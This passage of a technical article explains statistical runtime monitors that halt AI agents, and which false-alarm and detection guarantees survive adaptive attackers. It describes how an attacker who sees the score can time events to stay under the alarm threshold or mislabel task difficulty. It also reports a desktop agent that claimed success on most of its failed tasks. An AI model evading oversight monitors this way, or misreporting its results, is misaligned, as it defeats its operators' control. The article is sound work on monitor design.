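# Which statistical guarantees survive adaptive adversaries: false-alarm bounds and detection power

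## What a monitor that halts an agent can promise

A runtime monitor is a program that watches an autonomous agent at work and slows or halts it when the evidence of trouble is strong enough. The agent may be a language model with access to a bank account, or a robot that plans its own movements. Any such monitor sometimes halts an agent that was behaving well and sometimes lets a bad run go on. Statisticians have studied how to limit both errors since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and others founded sequential analysis, the theory of tests that examine data as they arrive. In 2025 and 2026 several groups applied that theory to AI agents.

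An attacker who feeds instructions to an agent can see which attempts worked and perhaps also the monitor's readings. The attacker can then use this information to choose the next attempt. Only some statistical guarantees hold when someone chooses the agent's data this way.

### The running example

An agent does tasks one after another. An event is a recorded bad outcome, such as a security violation, and each task ends either with an event (Y = 1) or without one (Y = 0). The operator accepts a reference rate of p0 = 0.10 as the normal probability of an event per task. The monitor keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and it permanently halts the agent once the score reaches 20. Singh (2026) analyses a monitor of nearly this design in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

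A simple rule for updating the score compares an event rate of 0.30 with the accepted rate of 0.10. An event is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it triples the score. A clean task is 0.70/0.90 times as likely, so it multiplies the score by 7/9. Three events in a row raise the score to 27 and halt the agent, while one event followed by four clean tasks leaves it at about 1.1, close to its starting value of 1.

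The null hypothesis is the set of data-generating processes under which the monitor should not raise an alarm. Here it contains every process in which the event probability on each task is at most 0.10, given everything observed before that task (the history, formally called a filtration). An alarm under any of these processes is a false alarm. The threshold of 20 is 1/alpha, where alpha = 0.05 is the false-alarm bound, an upper limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the run.

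The false-alarm bound depends on the words "given the history." Suppose one agent in ten is broken and produces an event on every task, while the other nine never produce any. For an agent picked at random, the event probability on any task is exactly 0.10, but one run in ten halts at the third task, which is twice the promised 0.05. The bound still holds because it applies only under the null hypothesis. This process lies outside that hypothesis, since after one event the probability of the next is 1. Halting the broken agent is also the right decision. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) identifies the step in its proof where a limit on the overall rate would be too weak and a limit on the rate given the past is needed.

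Detection power is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when an attack is under way. If an attack holds the event rate at 0.30 on every task, the score reaches 20 within ten tasks in 28% of runs, compared with 1% of runs at a steady rate of 0.10. Under this attack, a run that never ends triggers an alarm with probability 1, so a power figure means little without the run length.

Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of the attack and the alarm. It depends on relative entropy (also called Kullback-Leibler divergence), the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions when the data come from the first. The larger the relative entropy, the fewer observations it takes to tell the two distributions apart.

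Between event rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the relative entropy is about 0.154 per task in natural logarithms. The logarithm of the score must climb by log 20, about 3.0, so the average delay is at least 19.5 tasks. It can be as high as 27, because the last event usually carries the score past 20. By then the attack has caused six to eight events on average.

A monitor can detect more failures than another but take longer to do so. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared monitors that check a language model's solution to a mathematics problem step by step. They report that the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions than a plain threshold on the same signal, but caught them much later; the threshold fired about halfway through. Some of the extra detections came with too many false alarms, since one of the sequential tests exceeded its false-alarm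 limit on the weaker model at the strictest settings. Their delay figure also averages only over the wrong solutions that a monitor flagged, so a monitor that misses every hard case can still look fast.

### Who chooses the data

Sometimes no opponent is reacting to the monitor. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks. It failed 71 of them and ended 64 of those failures with a claim of success. They found no evidence of strategic deception and did not study evasion. The agent got stuck, repeated itself and then declared the job done. Data of this kind can still drift, and one task can affect the next.

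An oblivious attacker has a goal but cannot react. For online algorithms, *To buy or not to buy* (2025) defines such an adversary as one that must commit to the whole input sequence at the start. An example is someone who plants malicious instructions in a batch of documents before the agent opens the first one.

An adaptive adversary chooses each step after seeing the history. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives a small example of how much this can help. A computer keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache and, after each miss, evicts a page at random. An adversary who sees the result of the eviction can always request the absent page, forcing a miss every time. An oblivious adversary doesn't see the evictions and has to guess, so all n requests miss with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten requests.

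The adaptive adversary exploits its knowledge of how random events have turned out. In the running example, the randomness arises because not every attempt succeeds. An attacker who can see the score can act only while it is below 6.67, where a single event cannot raise it to 20, and wait the rest of the time. An oblivious attacker could do this only by knowing in advance which attempts will succeed.

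*Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) formally defines an adaptive strategy as a list of functions, one per round. The function for round k takes the k − 1 earlier observations and returns a probability distribution from a permitted set. In the running example, the function takes the earlier string of events and clean tasks and returns an event probability for the next task. The permitted set matters as much as the functions, because an adversary who may pick any probability between 0 and 0.10 is fully adaptive but never leaves the null hypothesis.

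Singh tested an attacker of this sort in live runs. The attacker's controller knew the monitor's exact rule and saw its current score, but the monitor still halted 45 of 48 deployments of 24 tasks each. It raised no alarms in 48 runs in which the attacker stayed inactive. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, so it is consistent with a 5% bound but only weak evidence for it.

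The monitor can be adaptive too, which raises a separate problem. An operator wants to check the score after every task and stop whenever it seems wise, but the false-alarm bound of an ordinary test doesn't cover repeated checks. Suppose the operator reruns a standard 5% test after each task, halting the agent whenever the probability of at least as many events as were observed, at a rate of 0.10, is 5% or less. Each check has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. But at a steady rate of 0.10, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 5.4% by the eighth task and approaches 100% as the run continues indefinitely.

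In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. As a remedy, they survey anytime-valid guarantees, which hold at all times simultaneously. The score in the running example has such a guarantee because it is a test supermartingale, meaning that it is never negative and, under the null hypothesis, is never expected to rise, whatever the history.

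With anytime validity, the guarantee holds even if the operator checks the results repeatedly and stops at any point. Whether it also holds when an attacker chooses the data depends on which processes it was proved for. Brandão and colleagues make the same distinction in their field, describing earlier work on adaptive testers as an entirely different model from theirs.

### The form of a guarantee

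Nearly every guarantee in this literature has the form "for every process in class C, the probability of X is at most a." Writing a published result this way makes its scope explicit. The table does this for four false-alarm guarantees, including those in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025).

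| Source | Class C | X | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurečka and colleagues | processes whose next-step probabilities stay, after every history, within the range a given model allows | an alarm at any time | alpha |
| *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* | processes whose expected loss, given the history, never exceeds a tolerated level | the score ever reaches 1/delta | delta |
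| Singh | unattacked runs whose event probability, given the history, never exceeds p0 | an alarm within a fixed number of tasks | alpha |
| Kumar and colleagues | successful runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs | an alarm during the run | alpha, with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration runs |

Kurečka and colleagues state that a process in their class may use a different permitted distribution at every time and after every history, so C already includes an adaptive adversary who stays within the permitted range. The class in *CURA* is a fixed distribution of successful runs, and Kumar and colleagues warn that their threshold needs recalibration when that distribution shifts. Schirmer and colleagues likewise assume that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. An attacker who changes the agent's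 tasks in response to its behavior can break either assumption without causing any bad outcome.

A guarantee therefore applies only if the attacker's behaviour lies in C. Suppose a saboteur wants a well-behaved agent halted. The saboteur watches the score and sends the agent its riskiest tasks when the score is high, but cannot push the event probability of any task above 0.10. This behaviour lies in the class for the running example, so the 5% bound applies. An attacker who pushes the probability to 0.30 is outside the class, and the 5% bound then neither limits the chance of an alarm nor guarantees one.

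### Two different worlds

A false-alarm bound applies when the null hypothesis holds, whereas a power claim applies when the attacker picks the data. Proving one does not by itself prove anything about the other. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that a rule that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero. Their method becomes that rule when it has too little calibration data. It sets its threshold from past successful runs, and needs at least 59 of them for a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence. With 58, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold is infinite and the monitor detects nothing.

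In *CURA*, a monitor with a false-alarm limit of 0.10 flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, missing 41 of 71. Kumar and colleagues state that their certificate bounds only false alarms, so it would still hold if the monitor had missed every failure. The 42.3% was measured on failures that nobody had designed to escape notice, so it cannot be read as detection power against an attacker.

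A power guarantee needs its own class, which specifies the attacks it covers. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) define the probabilities of false alarm and missed detection separately for each adversary strategy, then judge a test by its worst case over all strategies. This standard is strict, but their setting assumes that under the attack hypothesis every observation comes from a set of distributions disjoint from the normal set. The class therefore excludes an attacker who behaves normally for fifty tasks and then attacks, however adaptive its attackers are in other respects.

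The false-alarm bound and the power guarantee also differ in who controls whether their assumptions hold. For the false-alarm bound, the operator can study the agent's normal behaviour before deployment and set the reference rate with some margin. The power guarantee covers only a certain class of attacks, and the attacker, who chooses the attack, has every reason to pick one outside that class.

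### The five promises

Operators want more from a monitor than a low false-alarm rate. On the running example, the promises at issue are these:

- Few false alarms. For every process whose event probability never exceeds 0.10 given the history, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05.
- Detection. For every attack in a stated class, the probability that the score never reaches 20 is at most some small number.
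- Speed. For every attack in a stated class, the probability that the alarm takes more than d tasks from the start of the attack is at most some small number. Many authors bound the average delay instead.
- Limited harm. For every process in a stated class, the probability that the excess events before the halt go above a stated limit is at most some small number. Excess events are those beyond what the reference rate would give over the same tasks: eight events in thirty tasks is an excess of five.
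- A tested error rate that lasts. For every agent in a stated class, the probability that its error rate in use is higher than the level certified by a finite test is at most some small number.

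## Why false-alarm bounds hold when the data are chosen adaptively

The false-alarm bound in the running example rests on a calculation about a single task. Suppose that, given everything observed so far, the next task produces an event with probability q. An event multiplies the score by 3 and a clean task multiplies it by 7/9, so the expected multiplier is

3q + (7/9)(1 − q) = 7/9 + (20/9)q.

This is 8/9 at q = 0.05, 1 at q = 0.10 and 13/9 at q = 0.30, so the score is not expected to rise on any task where q is at most 0.10.

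The expected multiplier does not depend on how q arose. An attacker may have picked q after studying every earlier result and the current score, or it may have drifted for unknown reasons.

The same argument works with any other rate r above 0.10 in place of 0.30. The multiplier is then r/0.10 after an event and (1 − r)/0.90 after a clean task. Its expected value is again 1 at q = 0.10 and less than 1 when q is lower.

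### From one task to the whole run

Write S(t) for the score after t tasks, with S(0) = 1. For a nonnegative score like this to be a test supermartingale, every process in the null hypothesis and every history must satisfy

E[S(t + 1) | history up to t] ≤ S(t).

The running example satisfies this because the next score is the present score times a multiplier that averages at most 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 1/alpha to at most alpha. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, trace it to Jean Ville's doctoral thesis of 1939. The proof is short:

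1. Freeze the score the first time it reaches 20. The frozen score F(t) moves with S(t) until then and stays put afterwards. The history shows whether the freeze has happened, so F is also a test supermartingale.
2. Average over all possible runs. Since F is never expected to rise, E[F(n)] ≤ E[F(n − 1)] ≤ … ≤ F(0) = 1.
3. Apply Markov's inequality: a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 can be 20 or more with probability at most 1/20. If an alarm has occurred by task n, then F(n) is at least 20. So the probability of an alarm by task n is at most 0.05.
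4. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a run that never ends.

A proof would normally use independence at step 2. The score is a product of multipliers, and for independent tasks the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. With an adaptive attacker, that equality is no longer guaranteed, because the event probability on the seventh task may depend on the first six results. Step 2 avoids the need for independence by removing one multiplier at a time, starting with the last. Once the first n − 1 results are known, the score so far is a fixed number, and the last multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 whatever those results were. The same argument then applies to task n − 1, and so on back to the first task.

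The 5% is an upper limit. In the running example, with a steady event rate of 0.10, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is a little over 3%. The chance is below 5% because the last event usually carries the score well past 20.

Even the saboteur described earlier, who cannot push any event probability above 0.10, can't raise the chance of a false alarm above this 3%. Watching the monitor doesn't help the saboteur in this example, because a higher score always makes an alarm more likely, so the best choice on every task is the largest permitted probability, whatever the current score.

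The bound applies to a whole run, judged from its start. Ramdas and colleagues also give a version for a run already in progress. In the running example, a well-behaved agent with a score of s has at most an s/20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an agent at 10 may have up to a 50% chance of a false alarm. This is consistent with the overall 5% bound, because at most one well-behaved run in ten ever reaches 10, and half of one tenth is 5%.

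### Checking an ordinary test after every task

By comparison, an ordinary 5% test checks the data once, after 30 tasks, and raises an alarm if there were at least seven events. At a steady rate of 0.10 per task, the probability of a false alarm is 2.6%. An adaptive saboteur who keeps every event probability at or below 0.10 cannot raise that probability. So the ordinary test's false-alarm bound also holds for adaptively chosen data, provided the time of the check is fixed in advance.

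Rerunning it after every task breaks the 5% limit. Within 20 tasks at a steady rate of 0.10, the chance of a false alarm is 9.1%, compared with 2.1% for the score. The score pays for this by requiring more events before it triggers an alarm:

| Tasks so far | Events needed by the ordinary 5% test | Events needed for a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 16 | 21 |

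As the run gets longer, the ordinary test's threshold falls towards 10% of all tasks. Random fluctuations in a process with a 10% event rate will eventually reach that threshold, so the test is certain to raise a false alarm. The score's threshold settles at about 18.6% of tasks, and a 10% process falls further and further below it, so most well-behaved runs never trigger the score. If the ordinary test is applied repeatedly, a saboteur can get the agent halted just by keeping the agent busy for long enough.

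Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1930s. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, describes how Joseph Rhine's laboratory stopped testing each subject for extra-sensory perception once the success rate looked statistically significant, then combined the results across subjects. Frank Anscombe later called stopping once the results look significant "sampling to a foregone conclusion", as Ramdas and colleagues note in their survey of anytime-valid methods.

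A false-alarm guarantee that covers only the moment when a run stops is as strong as one that covers the whole run, provided it holds for every stopping rule. Ramdas and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent: the chance of ever making a false claim is at most alpha, the chance of a false claim at the moment of stopping is at most alpha for every stopping rule, and the chance of a false claim at any moment picked in hindsight is at most alpha.

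### Changing the bets during a run

We can also read the score as a gambler's money. Shafer describes a game with three players. Forecaster announces a probability for the next outcome, Skeptic buys a bet at the price that probability implies, and Reality reveals the outcome. In the running example, the reference rate of 0.10 is the forecast, the monitor is Skeptic, and the agent and any attacker together play Reality. On each task the monitor stakes its whole score on a bet that pays 3 per unit staked after an event and 7/9 after a clean task. If the probability of an event is 0.10, the expected payoff is exactly 1 per unit staked, so the price is fair.

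Every player sees all earlier moves, and Shafer puts no other condition on what the players know or whether they collaborate. The game therefore allows for an attacker who has read the monitor's source code. Shafer does require Skeptic to start with one unit of money and never borrow more.

The operator may also change the bet partway through. Suppose that after fifty quiet tasks the operator starts to worry about a more aggressive attack and bets on an event rate of 0.50. The multipliers become 5 for an event and 5/9 for no event, which again average 1 at an event probability of 0.10. The operator only has to make the change before the next result is known.

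Shafer warns that Ville's inequality does not justify all of this freedom. In its usual form, the inequality assumes a fixed probability distribution and a betting strategy fixed in advance for every possible history. It allows the operator to stop at any time, but it does not cover an operator who redesigns later bets at will. Shafer prefers to justify that freedom directly from the betting game. The supermartingale proof also works if the history includes the operator's decisions, provided that the event probability given this larger history is still at most 0.10.

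Treating the score as money also explains how to interpret a past peak. Suppose a monitor logs the score without acting on it, and the score climbs to 15 and then falls back to 2. Shafer allows the operator to treat 1/15 as a p-value, which measures how surprising the data are under the null hypothesis. But only the current score of 2 counts as a direct measure of evidence, because the score represents the money a gambler has now, not money already lost. This distinction is also mathematically justified, because the expected score is at most 1 at any moment a stopping rule could choose, while the expected peak can be far higher.

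*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses bets that adapt to the data to check a robot's barrier certificate. The certificate is a function B that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of the robot. B is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. A robot that starts where B is 0.05 then leaves the safe region with probability at most 5%, again by Ville's inequality. But engineers often fit B to training data, and the condition on its expected value may fail in the real environment.

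The monitor by Cao and colleagues multiplies its score at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ from earlier steps and keeps it small enough that the score cannot go negative. If the certificate is sound, δ averages at most zero given the history, so the multiplier averages at most 1. The running example has the same form. With δ = Y − 0.10 and λ = 20/9, the multipliers are 3 and 7/9.

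This monitor doesn't need a model of the robot's dynamics, because the null hypothesis restricts only the expected change in B. Cao and colleagues interpret an alarm as evidence that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, not as a prediction that the robot is about to leave the safe region.

### Null hypotheses that permit a set of distributions

An operator rarely knows a system's normal behaviour exactly, so Kurečka and colleagues allow a set of next-step distributions after each history. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the current set. Multiplying the payoffs of fair bets gives a test supermartingale, so the proof above applies without change.

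One example is an agent that moves along a line of cells. Under the model, an attempt to move right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips to the left. A bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip has its highest expected payoff at a success probability of 0.85, where it equals 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The expected payoff stays below 1 throughout the range, so the bet is fair, and an environment that varies the probability within the range cannot make the score rise on average, even with full knowledge of the monitor's bets.

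They also give a general method for turning any guess into a fair bet. The method assigns a positive weight to each possible outcome, then divides the weights by their largest expected value over the permitted set. In the running example, weights of 27 for an event and 7 for a clean task have a largest expected value of 9, reached at an event probability of 0.10. Dividing by 9 gives 3 for an event and 7/9 for a clean task.

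The weights may come from anywhere, including a neural network trained during the run, because the division alone makes the bet fair. Bad weights can delay or prevent detection, but they cannot raise the monitor's false-alarm probability above the bound. Kurečka and colleagues give an example of missed detection in which they added a wind that pushes the agent to the right and let the agent choose left or right with equal probability. The wind made successes more common in one direction and less common in the other. These effects cancelled in an existing type of monitor that uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome, so it could not detect the wind.

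Their experiments included 148 settings in which the environment matched the model. They ran 300 trajectories of 10,000 steps in each setting, and fewer than 5% of the trajectories in every setting produced an alarm. This is evidence that the implementation is correct, but the bound itself comes from the proof.

### E-processes

Some null hypotheses restrict the run as a whole rather than each step separately. Suppose an agent has two legitimate modes, a routine mode with an event rate of 0.10 on every task and a maintenance mode with a rate of 0.40 on every task. The operator doesn't know which mode the agent is in, but a steady rate of 0.20 would mean something is wrong.

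No single sequence of fair bets can detect this. A bet that is fair at both 0.10 and 0.40 is also fair at every probability in between, because the expected payoff changes linearly with the probability. So if the rate stays at 0.20, the score is not expected to rise.

The operator can instead keep two scores and bet on a rate of 0.20 in each. The score that tests routine mode doubles after an event and shrinks by a factor of 8/9 after a clean task. The score that tests maintenance mode halves after an event and grows by a factor of 4/3 after a clean task. The operator raises an alarm only when both scores are at least 20. At a steady rate of 0.20, both scores grow in the long run, so the operator eventually raises an alarm.

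The false-alarm bound still holds. If the agent is in routine mode, the score that tests routine mode is a test supermartingale, and the smaller of the two scores never exceeds it. The same reasoning applies to maintenance mode, so in either mode the smaller score reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05.

Yet the smaller score is not a supermartingale. After one event, the two scores are 2 and 0.5. In routine mode, the smaller score after the next task is 0.67 with probability 0.9 and 0.25 with probability 0.1. Its expected value therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, although the agent is behaving normally.

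A score of this kind is called an e-process. It is nonnegative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1 no matter what rule decides when to stop. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not test supermartingales. The survey by Ramdas and colleagues describes the general construction as a gambler who plays a separate game against each part of the null hypothesis and reports the worst result. This construction also makes it possible to test some hypotheses for which fair bets on the full data are useless. For example, if the null hypothesis is that the data are exchangeable, every such bet is either constant or can only lose money, but useful e-processes exist.

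E-processes require care when an adversary is present. The null hypothesis in the example contains two processes, each with a fixed rate for the whole run, so it excludes an agent that switches between 0.10 and 0.40 from task to task. If the agent picks one of the two rates at random on each task, its overall event rate is 0.25, both scores grow, and an alarm is eventually certain. That alarm is false only if the operator regards switching as legitimate. In that case, the null hypothesis must allow either rate after every history, and the two-score method is not valid for this broader hypothesis.

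The null hypothesis of Kurečka and colleagues already permits such switching, and they prove that e-processes then offer no advantage over monitors built from fair bets. Their result covers sets of distributions with finitely many corners, such as all mixtures of a few given distributions or all distributions within given upper and lower limits. For any valid monitor of such a model, some monitor built from fair bets raises its alarm no later on every history that the model permits.

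### What "admissible" means

The running example uses a nonnegative supermartingale. The other anytime-valid monitors above also use one, either directly or as an upper bound on an e-process. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues show that any method must use one in this way unless it wastes part of its false-alarm allowance.

A valid test is admissible if no other valid test with the same alpha improves on it by sometimes raising the alarm sooner and never raising it later. For a null hypothesis that consists of a single process, Ramdas and colleagues describe the admissible tests completely. Each one raises its alarm when some nonnegative martingale reaches 1/alpha. A martingale is a score whose expected next value equals its present value. In an admissible test, it must either reach 1/alpha without overshooting or shrink to zero.

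By this standard, the running example is inadmissible because its score overshoots. When the score is 9, an event takes it to 27, although 20 would be enough. A smaller bet would take the score to exactly 20 after an event and to 7.78 after a clean task, compared with 7 under the original rule. At an event probability of 0.10, both bets have an expected value of 9.

The new monitor applies this cap whenever the score is high enough for one event to trigger an alarm. It never halts an agent later than the old monitor, and sometimes halts it earlier. If events occur on tasks 1, 2, 5 and 10, the original score is 17.9 after the tenth task and the run continues, while the capped score reaches 20 and the monitor halts the agent. At a steady rate of 0.10, the capped monitor has a false-alarm probability of exactly 5%, up from a little over 3%. This is the full allowance, and a saboteur who stays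 within the 0.10 limit still cannot raise the probability above it.

For null hypotheses with many processes, Ramdas and colleagues prove that admissible methods must still rely on nonnegative martingales, though the martingale may differ between processes. The two-mode agent, for example, needed one score per mode. For p-values, their proof uses a related object, the max-martingale. They also show that, under a mild technical condition, for every valid test there is an admissible test at least as good.

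An admissible monitor can still be bad at detecting attacks, because the definition of admissibility involves only the null hypothesis. One of the paper's examples is a p-value that a computer draws uniformly at random before the first observation and never changes. It is admissible because nothing can improve it without breaking its validity. The corresponding monitor would halt 5% of agents at the start and ignore everything they do afterwards. The theorem implies that a designer loses nothing by considering only martingale-based monitors, but choosing a useful one still requires some idea of the attack, or a bet spread over several possible attacks.

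### Audits that choose their own test cases

In the cases so far, an opponent chose the data. In an audit, the tester chooses them and deliberately adapts the choice to earlier results. Expert annotation is expensive, so auditors of AI systems often look at the first few failures and then concentrate on similar cases. An ordinary test of average accuracy is invalid for data gathered this way, because the auditor went looking for failures.

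Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by changing the null hypothesis to one in which the system meets a required accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. After each result, the auditor can choose any such subgroup, then draws a case from it at random and has the system's answer marked.

Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 55%. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.45/0.15 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, about 0.65. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 0.15 whichever subgroup the auditor picks, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. This is the same calculation as at the start of the section, with the auditor in the attacker's place. The bound requires the auditor to draw the case at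 random from the chosen subgroup. If the auditor instead selects a question because the system is sure to get it wrong, the probability of a wrong answer exceeds 0.15 even when every subgroup meets the required accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 science questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They simulated a system that was weak in chemistry, with chemistry accuracy between 25% and 40% in the most severe version and between 60% and 77% in the mildest. The required accuracy was 85% in every subgroup, and an audit could use at most 250 questions.

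The adaptive auditor had no information about which questions belonged to chemistry. After each result, it retrained a small group of neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the system was likely to fail. It found the weakness far more often than auditors whose sampling plan was fixed in advance. An auditor given the weakness's location at the start could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

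In 100 audits of a version of the simulated system with no weak subgroup, none of the methods reported one. This result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. That version's accuracy on chemistry was between 92% and 96%, so much of the data lay well inside the null hypothesis, where false alarms are rarer than the bound allows.

The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had marked each of 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers. The system matched 88% of these answers, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the required 83% in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories most without seeing these accuracies. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it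 was −0.84. In both experiments, the most successful score adjusted the failure rate it bet on as results came in. It also spread its stakes over several possible starting times, because an auditor may need a while to find the weakness.

Zhou and colleagues add a second test for systems that seem to pass, because an audit can miss a weakness that exists. The null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on weak subgroups within a budget of m cases. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find the weakness on the last permitted attempt. The budget was 40 cases in both experiments.

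A pass is evidence that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a weak subgroup when one exists. The auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness in chemistry. Those verdicts were mathematically correct because the audits had not homed in on a weak subgroup, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could easily mistake them for proof that the system is robust.

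## What can still break a false-alarm bound

The 5% bound in the running example is a theorem, so it can fail only if one of its assumptions is false. The proof assumes that the event probability never exceeds 0.10, the score is valid for the information the operator acts on, the reference rate is correct, and the records are accurate. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the agent behaves as it should.

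### Runs of hard tasks

An average event rate of 0.10 is not enough for the bound, as the example of one broken agent in ten showed. The bound assumes that the event probability, given the history, is at most 0.10 on every task, and even an honest agent can violate this. Suppose an honest agent causes an event on 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and one task in five is hard. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. If each task is hard or easy at random, and the history contains only past outcomes, the event probability is 0.10 every time and the bound holds. But if a batch of fifty tasks begins with its ten hard ones, the event rate is 0.30 for those ten tasks, and the monitor halts the agent during them in 28% of runs.

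The halt does not count as a false alarm, even though nobody attacked this agent and it worked as well as it ever does. In Shafer's betting game, a large score discredits only the forecasts, and the forecast of 0.10 was wrong for ten tasks.

If the assumed limit on the event probability is violated only slightly, a weaker false-alarm bound still holds. Suppose the probability never exceeds 0.12. The score may then rise on average, but the score raised to the power of about 0.73 does not, so this power is a test supermartingale. It equals about 8.9 when the score reaches the alarm threshold of 20, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of an alarm to 1/8.9, or 11%. If the limit is 0.15 instead, the same calculation gives 33%. If the probability stays above about 0.186, an alarm is certain in a run that never ends.

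One remedy is to vary the reference rate with task difficulty. An operator could use 0.05 for easy tasks and 0.30 for hard ones. Shafer's game allows this because Forecaster can give a new probability before every outcome, without a plan fixed in advance. On a hard task, a bet on an event rate of 0.60 multiplies the score by 2 after an event and by 4/7 after a clean task, which average 1 at a rate of 0.30. The remedy works only if the difficulty labels are right. An attacker who controls the labels can mark easy tasks as hard, then raise the event rate on those tasks from 0.05 to 0.30 without making the score rise on average.

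### Information that the score leaves out

Suppose, in the earlier case where hard tasks turn up at random, that the operator learns each task's difficulty just before the agent starts it. Given this information, the event probability on a hard task is 0.30, so the score is not a supermartingale with respect to the history that includes task difficulty. The effect on the false-alarm bound depends on how the operator uses the information.

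An operator who uses task difficulty to choose bets can break the false-alarm bound completely. Suppose the operator bets only on hard tasks and leaves the score unchanged on easy ones. The score then grows as it would under an attack with an event rate of 0.30. A false alarm is certain in the long run and comes after roughly 100 to 135 tasks on average, even though the event probability given past outcomes stays at 0.10.

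Using the information only to decide when to stop does less harm. Suppose the operator keeps the original bets and stops just before the first easy task. With probability 0.8 the operator stops at once, with a score of 1. Each further hard task has probability 0.2 and multiplies the score by 13/9 on average, which contributes a factor of 0.2 × 13/9 ≈ 0.289. The expected score at the stop is therefore 0.8 × (1 + 0.289 + 0.289² + …) = 1.125, above the permitted 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is still at most 5%, because with the original bets the score depends only on the outcomes, and stopping early cannot make it reach 20 in a run where it otherwise would not.

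Choe and Ramdas (2024) prove in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that the same split holds in general. If a bound on the probability of an alarm holds for every stopping rule based on a summary of the data, it also holds for every stopping rule based on the full data. A bound on the expected score at the stopping time may not carry over.

The main example is the conformal test martingale, a score for testing whether observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Each observation, here a 0 or a 1, receives a number s between 0 and 1 that ranks it against the observations so far, with ties broken at random. If the null hypothesis is true, these numbers are independent and uniform. To someone who sees only the numbers s, a score that is multiplied by 0.5 + s at each step is then not expected to rise.

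Choe and Ramdas generated independent data with 30% ones and stopped at the first five zeros in a row in the raw data. Over 10,000 simulations, the score at the stop averaged 1.39, although the null hypothesis was true. The average was this high because zeros receive the higher values of s. Once the share of ones has settled near 30%, a zero multiplies the score by about 1.15 on average and a one by about 0.65, so the rule stops just after five multipliers that tend to raise the score.

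A monitor that only halts the agent at a score of 20 keeps its false-alarm bound here. The problem arises when the operator uses the stopped score for something else, such as the starting score of a second monitor. That monitor then starts at 1.39 on average instead of 1, so the limit on its false-alarm probability rises from 5% to 1.39/20, about 7%.

Averaging two scores raises the same difficulty, though operators have good reason to do it because different scores detect different problems. In experiments by Choe and Ramdas, the conformal score detected a temporary change in the event rate. A second score, an e-process valid for the raw data, missed that change but detected dependence between successive observations. The plain average of the two is not an e-process.

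The remedy is an adjuster, a function that converts the highest value a score has reached into a smaller value that is safe to use with the full data. One adjuster takes the square root of the peak and subtracts 1, so a peak of 20 counts as 3.5, and a peak of 441 counts as 20. Choe and Ramdas prefer another adjuster, which loses only a logarithmic factor when the evidence is strong. It turns a peak of 10,000 into 118, compared with 99 under the square-root rule. But it needs a peak of about 950 to reach 20, compared with 441. With this adjuster, the average at the five-zeros stop fell from 1.39 to 0.60.

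Some loss is unavoidable with this approach, because Choe and Ramdas prove that any increasing function of the peak that works for every e-process must be an adjuster. In return, the adjusted score never falls when the evidence later weakens.

### Reference behaviour estimated from past runs

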